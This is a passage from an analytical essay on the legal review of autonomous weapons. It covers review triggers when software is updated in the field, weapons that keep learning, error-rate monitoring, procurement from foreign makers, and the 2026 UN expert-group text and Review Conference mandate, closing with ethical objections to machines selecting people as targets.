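Australia has also brought other states together to compare review methods. Before the 2023 meeting, researchers went through ten years of submissions to the UN talks on autonomous weapons and found that positions on legal reviews had barely developed, according to the Lieber Institute's *State Submissions on the Legal Review of AWS and Possible Good Practices* (2024). The meeting nevertheless produced 30 elements of possible good practice. Experts from eight states attended the second meeting, which Wolf, Sanders and colleagues (2024) summarise in *Advancing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems*. At the third, in Geneva, government experts presented their national practices (*Progressing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, 2025).

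Goussac and Liivoja, who helped write the good practices, called the final version forthcoming in August 2025, and their July 2026 article on the subject does not mention a published version. The ICRC has been updating its own guide since at least 2020. In April 2026 it held an exchange in Kyiv on reviewing weapons that many groups develop and modify, according to HLS PILAC's *Legal Review of Weapons in the Context of Decentralized Development*.

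### Tyres on tanks and a software update in hours

Review triggers are hardest to apply to changes made near the front. In the exercise with tyres on tanks, the weapon needed new software to recognise the tanks again. McKee and Colclough say such updates may be needed within hours.

The quickest fix is to lower the score at which the weapon nominates a vehicle. The table shows what this could do on a road where one vehicle in a hundred is military:

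| Situation | Military vehicles nominated | Civilian vehicles nominated | Correct nominations per 1,000 vehicles | False nominations per 1,000 vehicles | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the tyres | 95% | 1 in 2,000 | 9.5 | 0.5 | 95% |
| Tyres, old software | 40% | 1 in 2,000 | 4 | 0.5 | 89% |
| Tyres, lower threshold | 95% | 1 in 200 | 9.5 | 5 | 66% |

With the lower threshold, the weapon finds the tanks again but makes ten times as many false nominations. Under the Army's rule, someone could argue that the weapon needs no new review because its intended use is still to attack tanks. But its effects have changed a great deal, and nobody would know that without testing for false nominations as well as missed tanks.

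The second row is easier to miss. If the state requires 95 per cent of nominations to be correct, the weapon fell below that standard as soon as the enemy started using the tyres, before anyone changed the software. It makes no more mistakes per civilian vehicle than before, but a larger share of its attacks are mistakes. If only modifications trigger a new review, this drop in accuracy would not lead to one.

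Retraining the network on pictures of tanks with tyres might work better than lowering the threshold. It might also teach the network to treat tyres as a sign of a tank, so that it mistakes a lorry carrying old tyres for one. Wood and Hamilton warn that small changes to the training data can alter a model's behaviour in ways that are hard to trace, so an engineer's assurance that "we only added some pictures" is weak evidence that the model otherwise behaves as before.

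McKee and Colclough suggest three ways to speed up reviews. Lawyers in the units could carry out preliminary reviews, headquarters could let commands in the theatre of war review certain changes to a weapon whose basic version it has already approved, or a central board could give urgent cases priority. The second option looks the most useful for the tyres, because headquarters would do the slow part of the review before the war. But lawyers in the theatre work close to the commanders who want the update, and may have no engineer to consult. Headquarters should therefore decide in advance what a change has to achieve, and leave the command in the theatre to check whether the change achieves it.

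For a retrained network, the approval in advance could require the following:

1. The engineers change only the recognition software. The list of targets, the boundary, the monitor and the minimum score stay as they are.
2. The new version makes no false nominations on 6,000 recordings of different civilian vehicles that its developers have never seen, including vehicles that carry tyres. The recordings match the conditions of use.
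3. It nominates enough of the disguised tanks, in new recordings, to keep the share of correct nominations at 95 per cent.
4. A lawyer and a test officer from outside the unit sign the result. The unit keeps the old version in case the new one has to be withdrawn.
5. The permission ends after 30 days unless the central reviewer confirms it.

The second test takes an hour and 40 minutes at one second per recording, but collecting the recordings could take months, so the state has to collect them in advance. The developers must not see the recordings, because they could then train the network to pass. They also should not keep submitting versions until one passes by luck.

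Other changes call for different treatment:

| Change | Suggested review |
|---|---|
| A replacement battery of the same type | None beyond routine technical checks |
| Retraining on listed targets | A theatre review, if headquarters has approved the tests in advance |
| A lower minimum score | A central review, because false nominations will probably rise |
| Pickup trucks added to the target list | A full review, because the trucks may be civilian |
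| A larger warhead | A full review, because more people near the target are at risk |

If the army cannot finish the tests in time, it can keep the old software and have people select the disguised tanks as targets. It has no reason to assume that an untested version will not attack the lorries, even when haste is justified because a tank may be shelling the army's own troops.

### Weapons that learn in the field

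Most recognition software learns only during development. Some systems can keep learning in use, so the version the reviewer approved may last only for the first few hours. If the army launches 200 such weapons and each learns from what it encounters, there will soon be 200 different versions.

Several lawyers propose repeated reviews after fielding. Because Article 36 is meant to prevent unlawful use, these reviews meet the duty only if each one covers the weapon's present behaviour and everything it could reasonably learn before the next review. Otherwise, a lawyer might examine a learned behaviour a month after the weapon adopted it, and the weapon would have spent that month attacking in a way that nobody had reviewed.

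How much a weapon may learn between reviews depends on the legal risk. A weapon might learn to aim slightly ahead of a moving vehicle, which helps it hit a target it had already identified. That would usually need no new review, provided that the change does not put more civilians in danger. But if the weapon learns that vehicles in a column are usually military, it could endanger refugees, who also travel in columns. A person has to review a change in who is at risk before the weapon acts on what it has learned.

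The same reasoning could set the interval between reviews. If the upper bound on the share of wrong nominations is *b*, the state's limit is *L* and learning can raise the share by at most *g* per day, the next review must come within

$$\frac{L-b}{g}$$

days. With the munition's 0.75 per cent, a limit of 1 per cent and a rise of at most 0.05 percentage points a day, that is five days. The trouble is *g*. Engineers generally cannot guarantee such a ceiling for a neural network that keeps adjusting itself, and without one the formula gives no safe interval at all.

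Engineers can freeze whatever determines the choice of target and let only low-risk functions, such as steering, continue to learn. Or the weapons can collect data in the field, and engineers can use that data to train a new version at a base and test it before sending it out. The army's weapons then adapt more slowly, but every weapon in use runs a version that someone has reviewed. For target recognition, the second approach seems clearly better.

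Later reviews also have a legal basis outside Article 36. Goussac and Liivoja (2026), in *Legal Reviews of Military AI*, point to the duty in the Geneva Conventions to ensure respect for the law, which covers existing weapons as well as new ones and continues after fielding. The Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* looks to cyber weapons for guidance. These weapons also change over time, and lawyers have already considered when they need a new review.

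### Monitoring the munition in service

The approval rests on assumptions that the army can confirm only by using the weapon. Two of these are that no more than 5 per cent of attempted attacks will stray into built-up areas and that the boundary will block 99 per cent of those that do. A log of blocked attacks gives early evidence about the first assumption. If the boundary blocks 40 of the first 200 attempted attacks, crews are straying at four times the assumed rate, and the army can learn this before anyone is hurt.

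The log should record every nomination, including those that led to no attack, with the image, score, position, time and software version. A loitering munition destroys its own memory when it strikes, so it has to send the record before impact. If jamming prevents this, the missing records will come disproportionately from the hardest conditions.

Finding out what the munition hit is harder still. Suppose it has carried out 50 attacks with no reported mistakes, but staff could confirm the target in only 30. The record then supports an upper bound of 9.5 per cent on the error rate, and only if the other 20 attacks were similar. A lack of reports from enemy-held territory is not evidence of success, so incident reports should also come from outside the firing unit, including from aid organisations and residents.

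The state should decide in advance what will lead it to suspend the munition. If it waits for three false engagements, a munition that is wrong in 5 per cent of its attacks will carry out 60 attacks on average before it is suspended. If the state suspends it after the first, the average is 20. However, suspending after the first false engagement also means that a munition with an acceptable error rate of 0.75 per cent will be suspended about once every 133 attacks.

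Suspending the munition in every unit seems justified while the cause is unknown, because a software fault would be present in every copy. Once investigators find the cause, the army can narrow the suspension. If the munition mistook a particular type of crane for a launcher, the army can keep it away from places with such cranes until engineers have corrected the fault. If a crew used an old map, that unit needs to correct its procedures, and the other units may be able to resume using the munition.

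Good results can also justify wider use, but only if they come from the conditions that use would involve. For example, the army can safely collect evidence on snow by flying the munition over it without a warhead, letting it nominate vehicles, and having an observer check each nomination. If the munition makes 299 independent nominations without a mistake, the state can consider permitting its use over snow.

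Smoke is different because the munition has already failed in it. If its true error rate in smoke is the 3 per cent seen in the trials, the munition has about a one in 9,000 chance of making 299 correct nominations in a row. More flights with the same version would almost certainly confirm the failure, so the army needs new software or a good operator.

### Buying a weapon without seeing the maker's tests

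A state that imports the munition may receive a brochure that describes it as "99 per cent accurate" but does not mention smoke. Goussac and Liivoja stress that the state remains responsible for the review, although private companies hold much of the information. They list trade secrets, possible liability, classification and the state's own lack of experts as obstacles.

The buyer has the most influence before it signs the contract. The contract can give the buyer's reviewers the raw test results, including failed trials, and the right to run their own tests. It should also forbid the maker to install updates without the buyer's consent. Companies increasingly supply military AI as a service that they keep updating, so without that term a weapon's software could change the day after it passes review.

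If the maker will not share its results, an independent laboratory could examine them under a confidentiality agreement. The buyer can also test the munition itself, with a lamp in place of the warhead, but may not be able to afford hundreds of nominations in each condition. Every condition that neither side can document remains a decision gap. A state with little data may therefore have to accept much narrower permitted uses than the maker's own army has for the same weapon.

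The exporting state's review is useful evidence but cannot replace the buyer's own. The exporter may have trained its crews for longer than the buyer will, or may expect to fight in a desert, while the buyer's border runs through farmland full of tractors.

Wood and Hamilton propose placing legal and operational advisers inside defence companies, whom the companies could consult when they wished. The advisers would help catch faults while they are still easy to correct, and help produce the evidence that reviewers need. But a company with something to hide could choose not to consult them, and an adviser who helped shape a weapon may find it hard to reject later. Someone other than the adviser should sign the approval, and the buyer should still have the right to see the results of failed trials.

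## Whether restrictions set by each state are enough

The state that wants to use the munition also sets its error limit, chooses the trials and keeps the results, so the approval depends on that state doing the work competently and honestly. Since 2014 governments have discussed whether this is enough or whether they should agree on restrictions for all states, mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The convention has 128 member states and regulates weapons through separate protocols, each of which binds only the states that accept it. Its 1995 protocol on blinding lasers banned the weapon before anyone had used it, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026).

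### The case for leaving restrictions to national reviews

According to Jurist, Russia contends that the law of armed conflict already governs autonomous weapons. The United States argued in November 2026 that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. The ICRC partly agrees, since it thinks the existing rules impose strict constraints and prohibit some autonomous weapons. But it wants states to spell out the specific limits that follow from those rules. A commander who knows the duty to take feasible precautions may still not know whether nine hours is too long for a munition to search for radars.

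A reviewer can set a time limit for one munition in one kind of place, which is hard to do in a treaty. Twenty minutes of operation may be too long beside a busy road, while a ship's gun may have to stay on all night. Anderson, Reisner and Waxman also say that a weapon's lawfulness depends on where it is used. A treaty could still require every state to set a time limit and leave the figure to the reviewer.

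A harder objection is that a general rule may forbid attacks that the law allows. For example, a treaty might let autonomous weapons attack only objects that are military by nature. If an armed group drove rocket launchers on pickup trucks across a desert with no civilians in it, the treaty would forbid an autonomous weapon from attacking the pickups, even though the attack would probably be lawful without the treaty. The United States also argues that autonomous functions can reduce the danger to civilians when armed forces use them properly. If that is right, a broad ban could lead to more civilian deaths.

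Supporters of such a rule can reply that the army could still attack the pickups. The rule would let a person choose each truck and send the weapon after it, because a weapon used that way is not autonomous. The army could no longer attack without a radio link, or faster than its operators can choose targets. That loss seems small when the targets are trucks in a desert, but it may be too great for a ship that faces thirty armed speedboats.

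The American paper also supports a non-binding text because states could revise it as technology changes and apply it without waiting for ratification. This is an advantage, but states can also loosen such rules quickly. The presidential memorandum that gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its directive shows how fast a national policy can change, and a state at war will be under more pressure to change its policy.

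### The case against

Buchan suspects that many parties to Additional Protocol I never review their weapons. A state without reviewers cannot set the restrictions described so far. Training lawyers and testers might help more than a new treaty, which would not supply reviewers. But even an army without a test agency could follow a simple treaty rule, such as a ban on autonomous attacks on people.

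Secrecy makes it hard to know how well the existing reviews work. Boulanin has argued that more openness about how states review weapons would help other states set up their own reviews. But publishing test results can help an enemy. If the state published the munition's results in smoke, the enemy would burn tyres beside its own launchers. This is a good reason to keep the results secret, but not the required standard or the test method. A state could publish that it allows 1 per cent of attacks to be false engagements, at 95 per cent confidence, without revealing the conditions in which the munition fails.

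States could also share results with allies that buy the same weapon. Suppose ten states each run 40 independent trials of the munition on clear open ground and none sees a wrong nomination. From its own trials, each state can show only that the error rate is below about 7.2 per cent. If they pool all 400 trials, they can show that it is below 0.75 per cent, provided they tested the same version in the same conditions.

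States also apply different standards. The Netherlands and the United States, for example, disagree about whether a review must cover the targeting rules. Even two states with the same limit can reach opposite results. In smoke, the munition's error rate in the trials was 3 per cent, with an upper bound of 5.8 per cent. If the limit is 5 per cent, a state that applies it to the trial rate will approve use in smoke, while one that applies it to the upper bound will refuse.

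A manufacturer can exploit such differences, and it can also benefit from luck. Suppose that a weapon falls just short of the required standard and has a 5 per cent chance of passing each state's trials. If ten states test it independently, the chance that at least one approves it is

$$1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 0.40$$

The manufacturer can then advertise a weapon that "passed legal review" without mentioning the other nine. Defenders of national reviews may answer that states interpret most of the law of armed conflict for themselves and their armies have different needs. That justifies permitting different uses, but hardly counting mistakes in different ways.

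The last complaint is that the state judges its own weapon. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, wants a treaty to make every provision that prevents harm a legal requirement, and points out that Article 36 already requires weapons reviews. Eisner describes the Pentagon's uneven compliance with its own AI guidelines, which supports the worry about voluntary rules. But a state has its own reasons to judge its weapons honestly, because a weapon that misidentifies trucks may also fire at friendly ones, just as Patriot missile systems have fired at friendly aircraft.

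A treaty would not remove the problem either. If it banned unpredictable weapons, each state would still decide whether its own weapon was unpredictable, unless the treaty also created inspectors, and few armies would let foreign inspectors read their targeting software. More realistically, a treaty could include some rules that outsiders can check without seeing the software. For example, witnesses and wreckage may reveal that a sentry gun shot at people by itself, although wreckage cannot show whether the reviewer used an upper bound.

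### The ICRC's two bans and its limits on everything else

The ICRC has called for binding rules since 2021. It would ban two kinds of weapon: unpredictable autonomous weapons, and as ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* puts it, those "designed or used to apply force against persons". It would restrict all other autonomous weapons through a combination of limits:

- on the types of target, which would have to be military objectives by nature
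- on the duration, area and scale of use
- on the situations of use, which would have to be places without civilians or civilian objects
- on how people and the weapon work together, so that someone can supervise it, intervene in time and switch it off.

In August 2026, before the final session of the UN expert group, the ICRC (2026) again asked states to ban the use of autonomous weapons against people and to limit the weapons' targets to objects that are military objectives by nature.

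The ban on targeting people would still allow a weapon to attack a crewed tank, because the target is the tank. The machine gun that Sanders and Copeland reviewed could no longer choose people to fire at, even if it were very good at sparing civilians. The approval of the hypothetical munition already contains most of the other limits. A crew could keep using Phalanx to shoot down missiles, but might have to select small-boat targets itself, because many of the boats that threaten warships are civilian models.

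Much of this would put in writing what armed forces already do, so a sceptic could ask why states need a treaty. The ICRC answers that current limits are loosening and do not fully address its concerns. A sceptic could also ask a harder question, which is why the limits should remain once weapons become reliable, if they exist only because today's weapons are not. The ICRC's answer is partly legal, because it thinks commanders must be able to judge each attack in advance, and partly ethical.

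### What the UN expert group agreed in 2023 and 2026

The Group of Governmental Experts under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons adopts its texts by consensus. In its 2023 report, the group agreed that states must not use autonomous weapons that cannot comply with the law of armed conflict. It also agreed that, when necessary, states should limit the types of target and the duration, area and scale of use, and should train operators.

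The group adopted a fuller text on 4 September 2026. According to 日本時事新聞, it covers weapons that identify, select and attack targets without an operator's intervention. It excludes cases where the person who plans or carries out the attack determines the specific target and timing. To comply with the law, states are to keep these weapons under responsible human command and control, set appropriate limits on target, duration, area and scale, and make it possible to stop or disable them where feasible. The text also calls for measures against biased data and automation bias.

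The table compares what each would require if states made it binding.

| | ICRC's proposals | 2023 report | 2026 text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bans | Unpredictable weapons, and weapons that target people | Only weapons that cannot comply with existing law | Existing general rules, with neither of the ICRC's two bans |
| Use limits | Target type, duration, area, scale and absence of civilians, for every weapon | Target type, duration, area and scale, when necessary | Appropriate limits on the same four things |
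| Built-in limits | A way to deactivate the weapon | None by name | A way to stop or disable the weapon, where feasible |
| Required human input | Supervision and intervention, but no approval of each attack | Training and instructions, but no approval of each attack | Responsible command and control, but no approval of each attack |
| Verification | No error rate or number of trials | Each state determines whether its weapon is lawful | Measures against bias, but no common test |

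Most of the restrictions in all three columns are limits on use. None of the proposals would require a state to build a boundary or a cap on attacks into the weapon, or to have a person confirm that a target, such as a truck, is military. A state could therefore comply with the 2026 text by giving commanders a map of where the weapon may be used and a way to switch it off, although operators who can only stop an attack often notice a mistake too late. The national reviewer would still decide whether the weapon also needs a monitor or an operator's approval.

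Verification is the weakest part of restrictions set by each state. The ICRC's proposed ban on unpredictable weapons would at least push states to produce evidence, because a state that has never tested a weapon in snow can hardly predict what it will do there. In comments on a March 2026 draft, Stop Killer Robots welcomed a paragraph on adequately understanding a weapon's effects in its context of use, but people can disagree about what "adequately" means as easily as about what "populated" means.

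There are also disagreements behind the consensus. According to a UN transcript, Türkiye said that references to control and human judgement set no new legal standards and do not require constant direct human control at every phase of use. The ICRC complained that the group had failed to agree on the content of prohibitions and restrictions and had mostly confirmed general principles. The ban on unpredictable weapons had broad support but did not reach the final text. This is partly a result of the group's method. An earlier draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), included the condition that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has", so one dissatisfied state could hold up a paragraph that all the others supported.

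### The Seventh Review Conference

The parties to the convention met in Geneva from 16 November 2026 to decide what to do with the text. On 29 October, 163 states had voted in a UN General Assembly committee for a resolution that called on the parties to move to negotiations. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against it, and nine states, including China, abstained. Support for binding rules was narrower. At the conference, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that were, in Jurist's words, "supporting or open to negotiating a binding instrument".

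Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted the fastest timetable. They argued that states should settle the remaining disputes in negotiations instead of repeating the same discussions. Løvold (2026) reports in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador due to chair one of the conference's committees, offered a compromise.

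| Proposal | Product | Deadline | Meetings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven states | A binding protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 days in 2027 |
| Schialer | A binding protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 days a year |
| United States | A non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 days a year |
| Adopted mandate | An instrument of undecided legal status | Report in 2028 | 10 days a year |

The conference ended on 21 November. An AFP story published by Geo News, *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026), reports that around 100 countries had wanted binding rules soon, that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this, and that the result left open whether any future measures would be binding.

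States spent most of the final night negotiating the exact wording of the mandate. According to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), a newsletter article critical of the outcome, the proposal at about 2 a.m. was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". By 3:30 a.m. the states had settled on a mandate to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

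Under this mandate, the expert group will work on how existing law applies to autonomous weapons, which measures would help states apply it, and whether the law needs codifying or developing. In its 2028 report, the group will recommend whether states should adopt the instrument as a binding protocol. Its first session is due to begin on 1 March 2027.

The Swiss foreign ministry called the result "a significant step forward" in a statement reproduced in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). The ICRC regretted that states had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate. Both reactions are fair. The group previously had only to list elements of an instrument, and now it has to draft one. But it still decides by consensus, so Russia or the United States can block a recommendation for a binding protocol in 2028, as they blocked the mandate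 in 2026. Until then, a reviewer has the same legal duties as before the conference.

States that want a treaty sooner could negotiate it elsewhere, as they did with the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines. 日本時事新聞 sets out the main objection from the standpoint of Japan's interests: if China, Russia, North Korea and the United States stayed out, a treaty would bind Japan but not the armed neighbours whose weapons worry it. This objection is strongest for limits that go beyond existing law and mean giving up a military advantage, but has little force for limits that a state needs to comply with existing law. A state must respect the law of armed conflict even when its enemy does not.

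### Decisions that should perhaps stay with people

Many people would object to an autonomous sentry gun even if it distinguished combatants from civilians better than any soldier and never fired at anyone who was surrendering. Christof Heyns, then the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, argued in 2013 that machines should not have the power of life and death over people because they lack morality and mortality. On this view, it is wrong to kill someone when no human has considered whether to spare them, even if the machine makes fewer errors than a soldier would.

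A critic could answer that a gunner who shells a trench 15 kilometres away does not consider each soldier in it either. The gunner did choose that trench on that day and could have refused, whereas someone who switches on a sentry gun for a month chooses nobody in particular. This difference is real but one of degree, and it shrinks when the gun is used for less time and over a smaller area. The critic could add that if the gun would kill fewer civilians than human soldiers would kill, anyone who insists on using soldiers must either accept the additional deaths or deny that such a gun could be built, which is a claim for testers to examine.

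The objection is also a much better argument for banning autonomous attacks on people than for banning autonomous weapons in general. When a ship's gun shoots down a missile, there is no person in the missile whose life anyone should have weighed.

Defenders of national reviews reply that this is an ethical claim, whereas the reviewer's job is to determine whether international law forbids the weapon. The ICRC makes the same distinction when it treats ethical concerns as something that states must address "in addition to satisfying legal requirements". A reviewer who limits a weapon's use should record whether the reason is technical or ethical, because later reviewers will need to know. Suppose that an approval forbids use against people and gives no reason. Ten years later, the reviewer of a much better gun can't tell whether the limit made up for poor recognition, in which case new trials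 could show that it is no longer needed, or expressed an ethical policy that trials can't settle. A government can adopt an ethical limit as national policy, and the reviewer then applies it in the last step of the traditional review. Japan, for instance, declared in 2024 that it had no intention of developing lethal autonomous weapons without any human involvement.

Moral and legal arguments partly overlap. The Geneva Conventions contain the Martens Clause, which preserves people's protection under "the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience". Some lawyers think this can make widespread moral revulsion legally relevant, while others doubt that the clause can prohibit a weapon by itself. The ICRC's view that people must make the legal judgements is also a legal argument, based on rules addressed to "those who plan or decide upon an attack". Jensen rejects that argument,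 and a reviewer has to take a position on it.

Treaty negotiators may consider whether it is degrading to be killed by a machine, a question a legal reviewer does not have to decide. They can ban a weapon because they find it repugnant, even if existing law would allow it.
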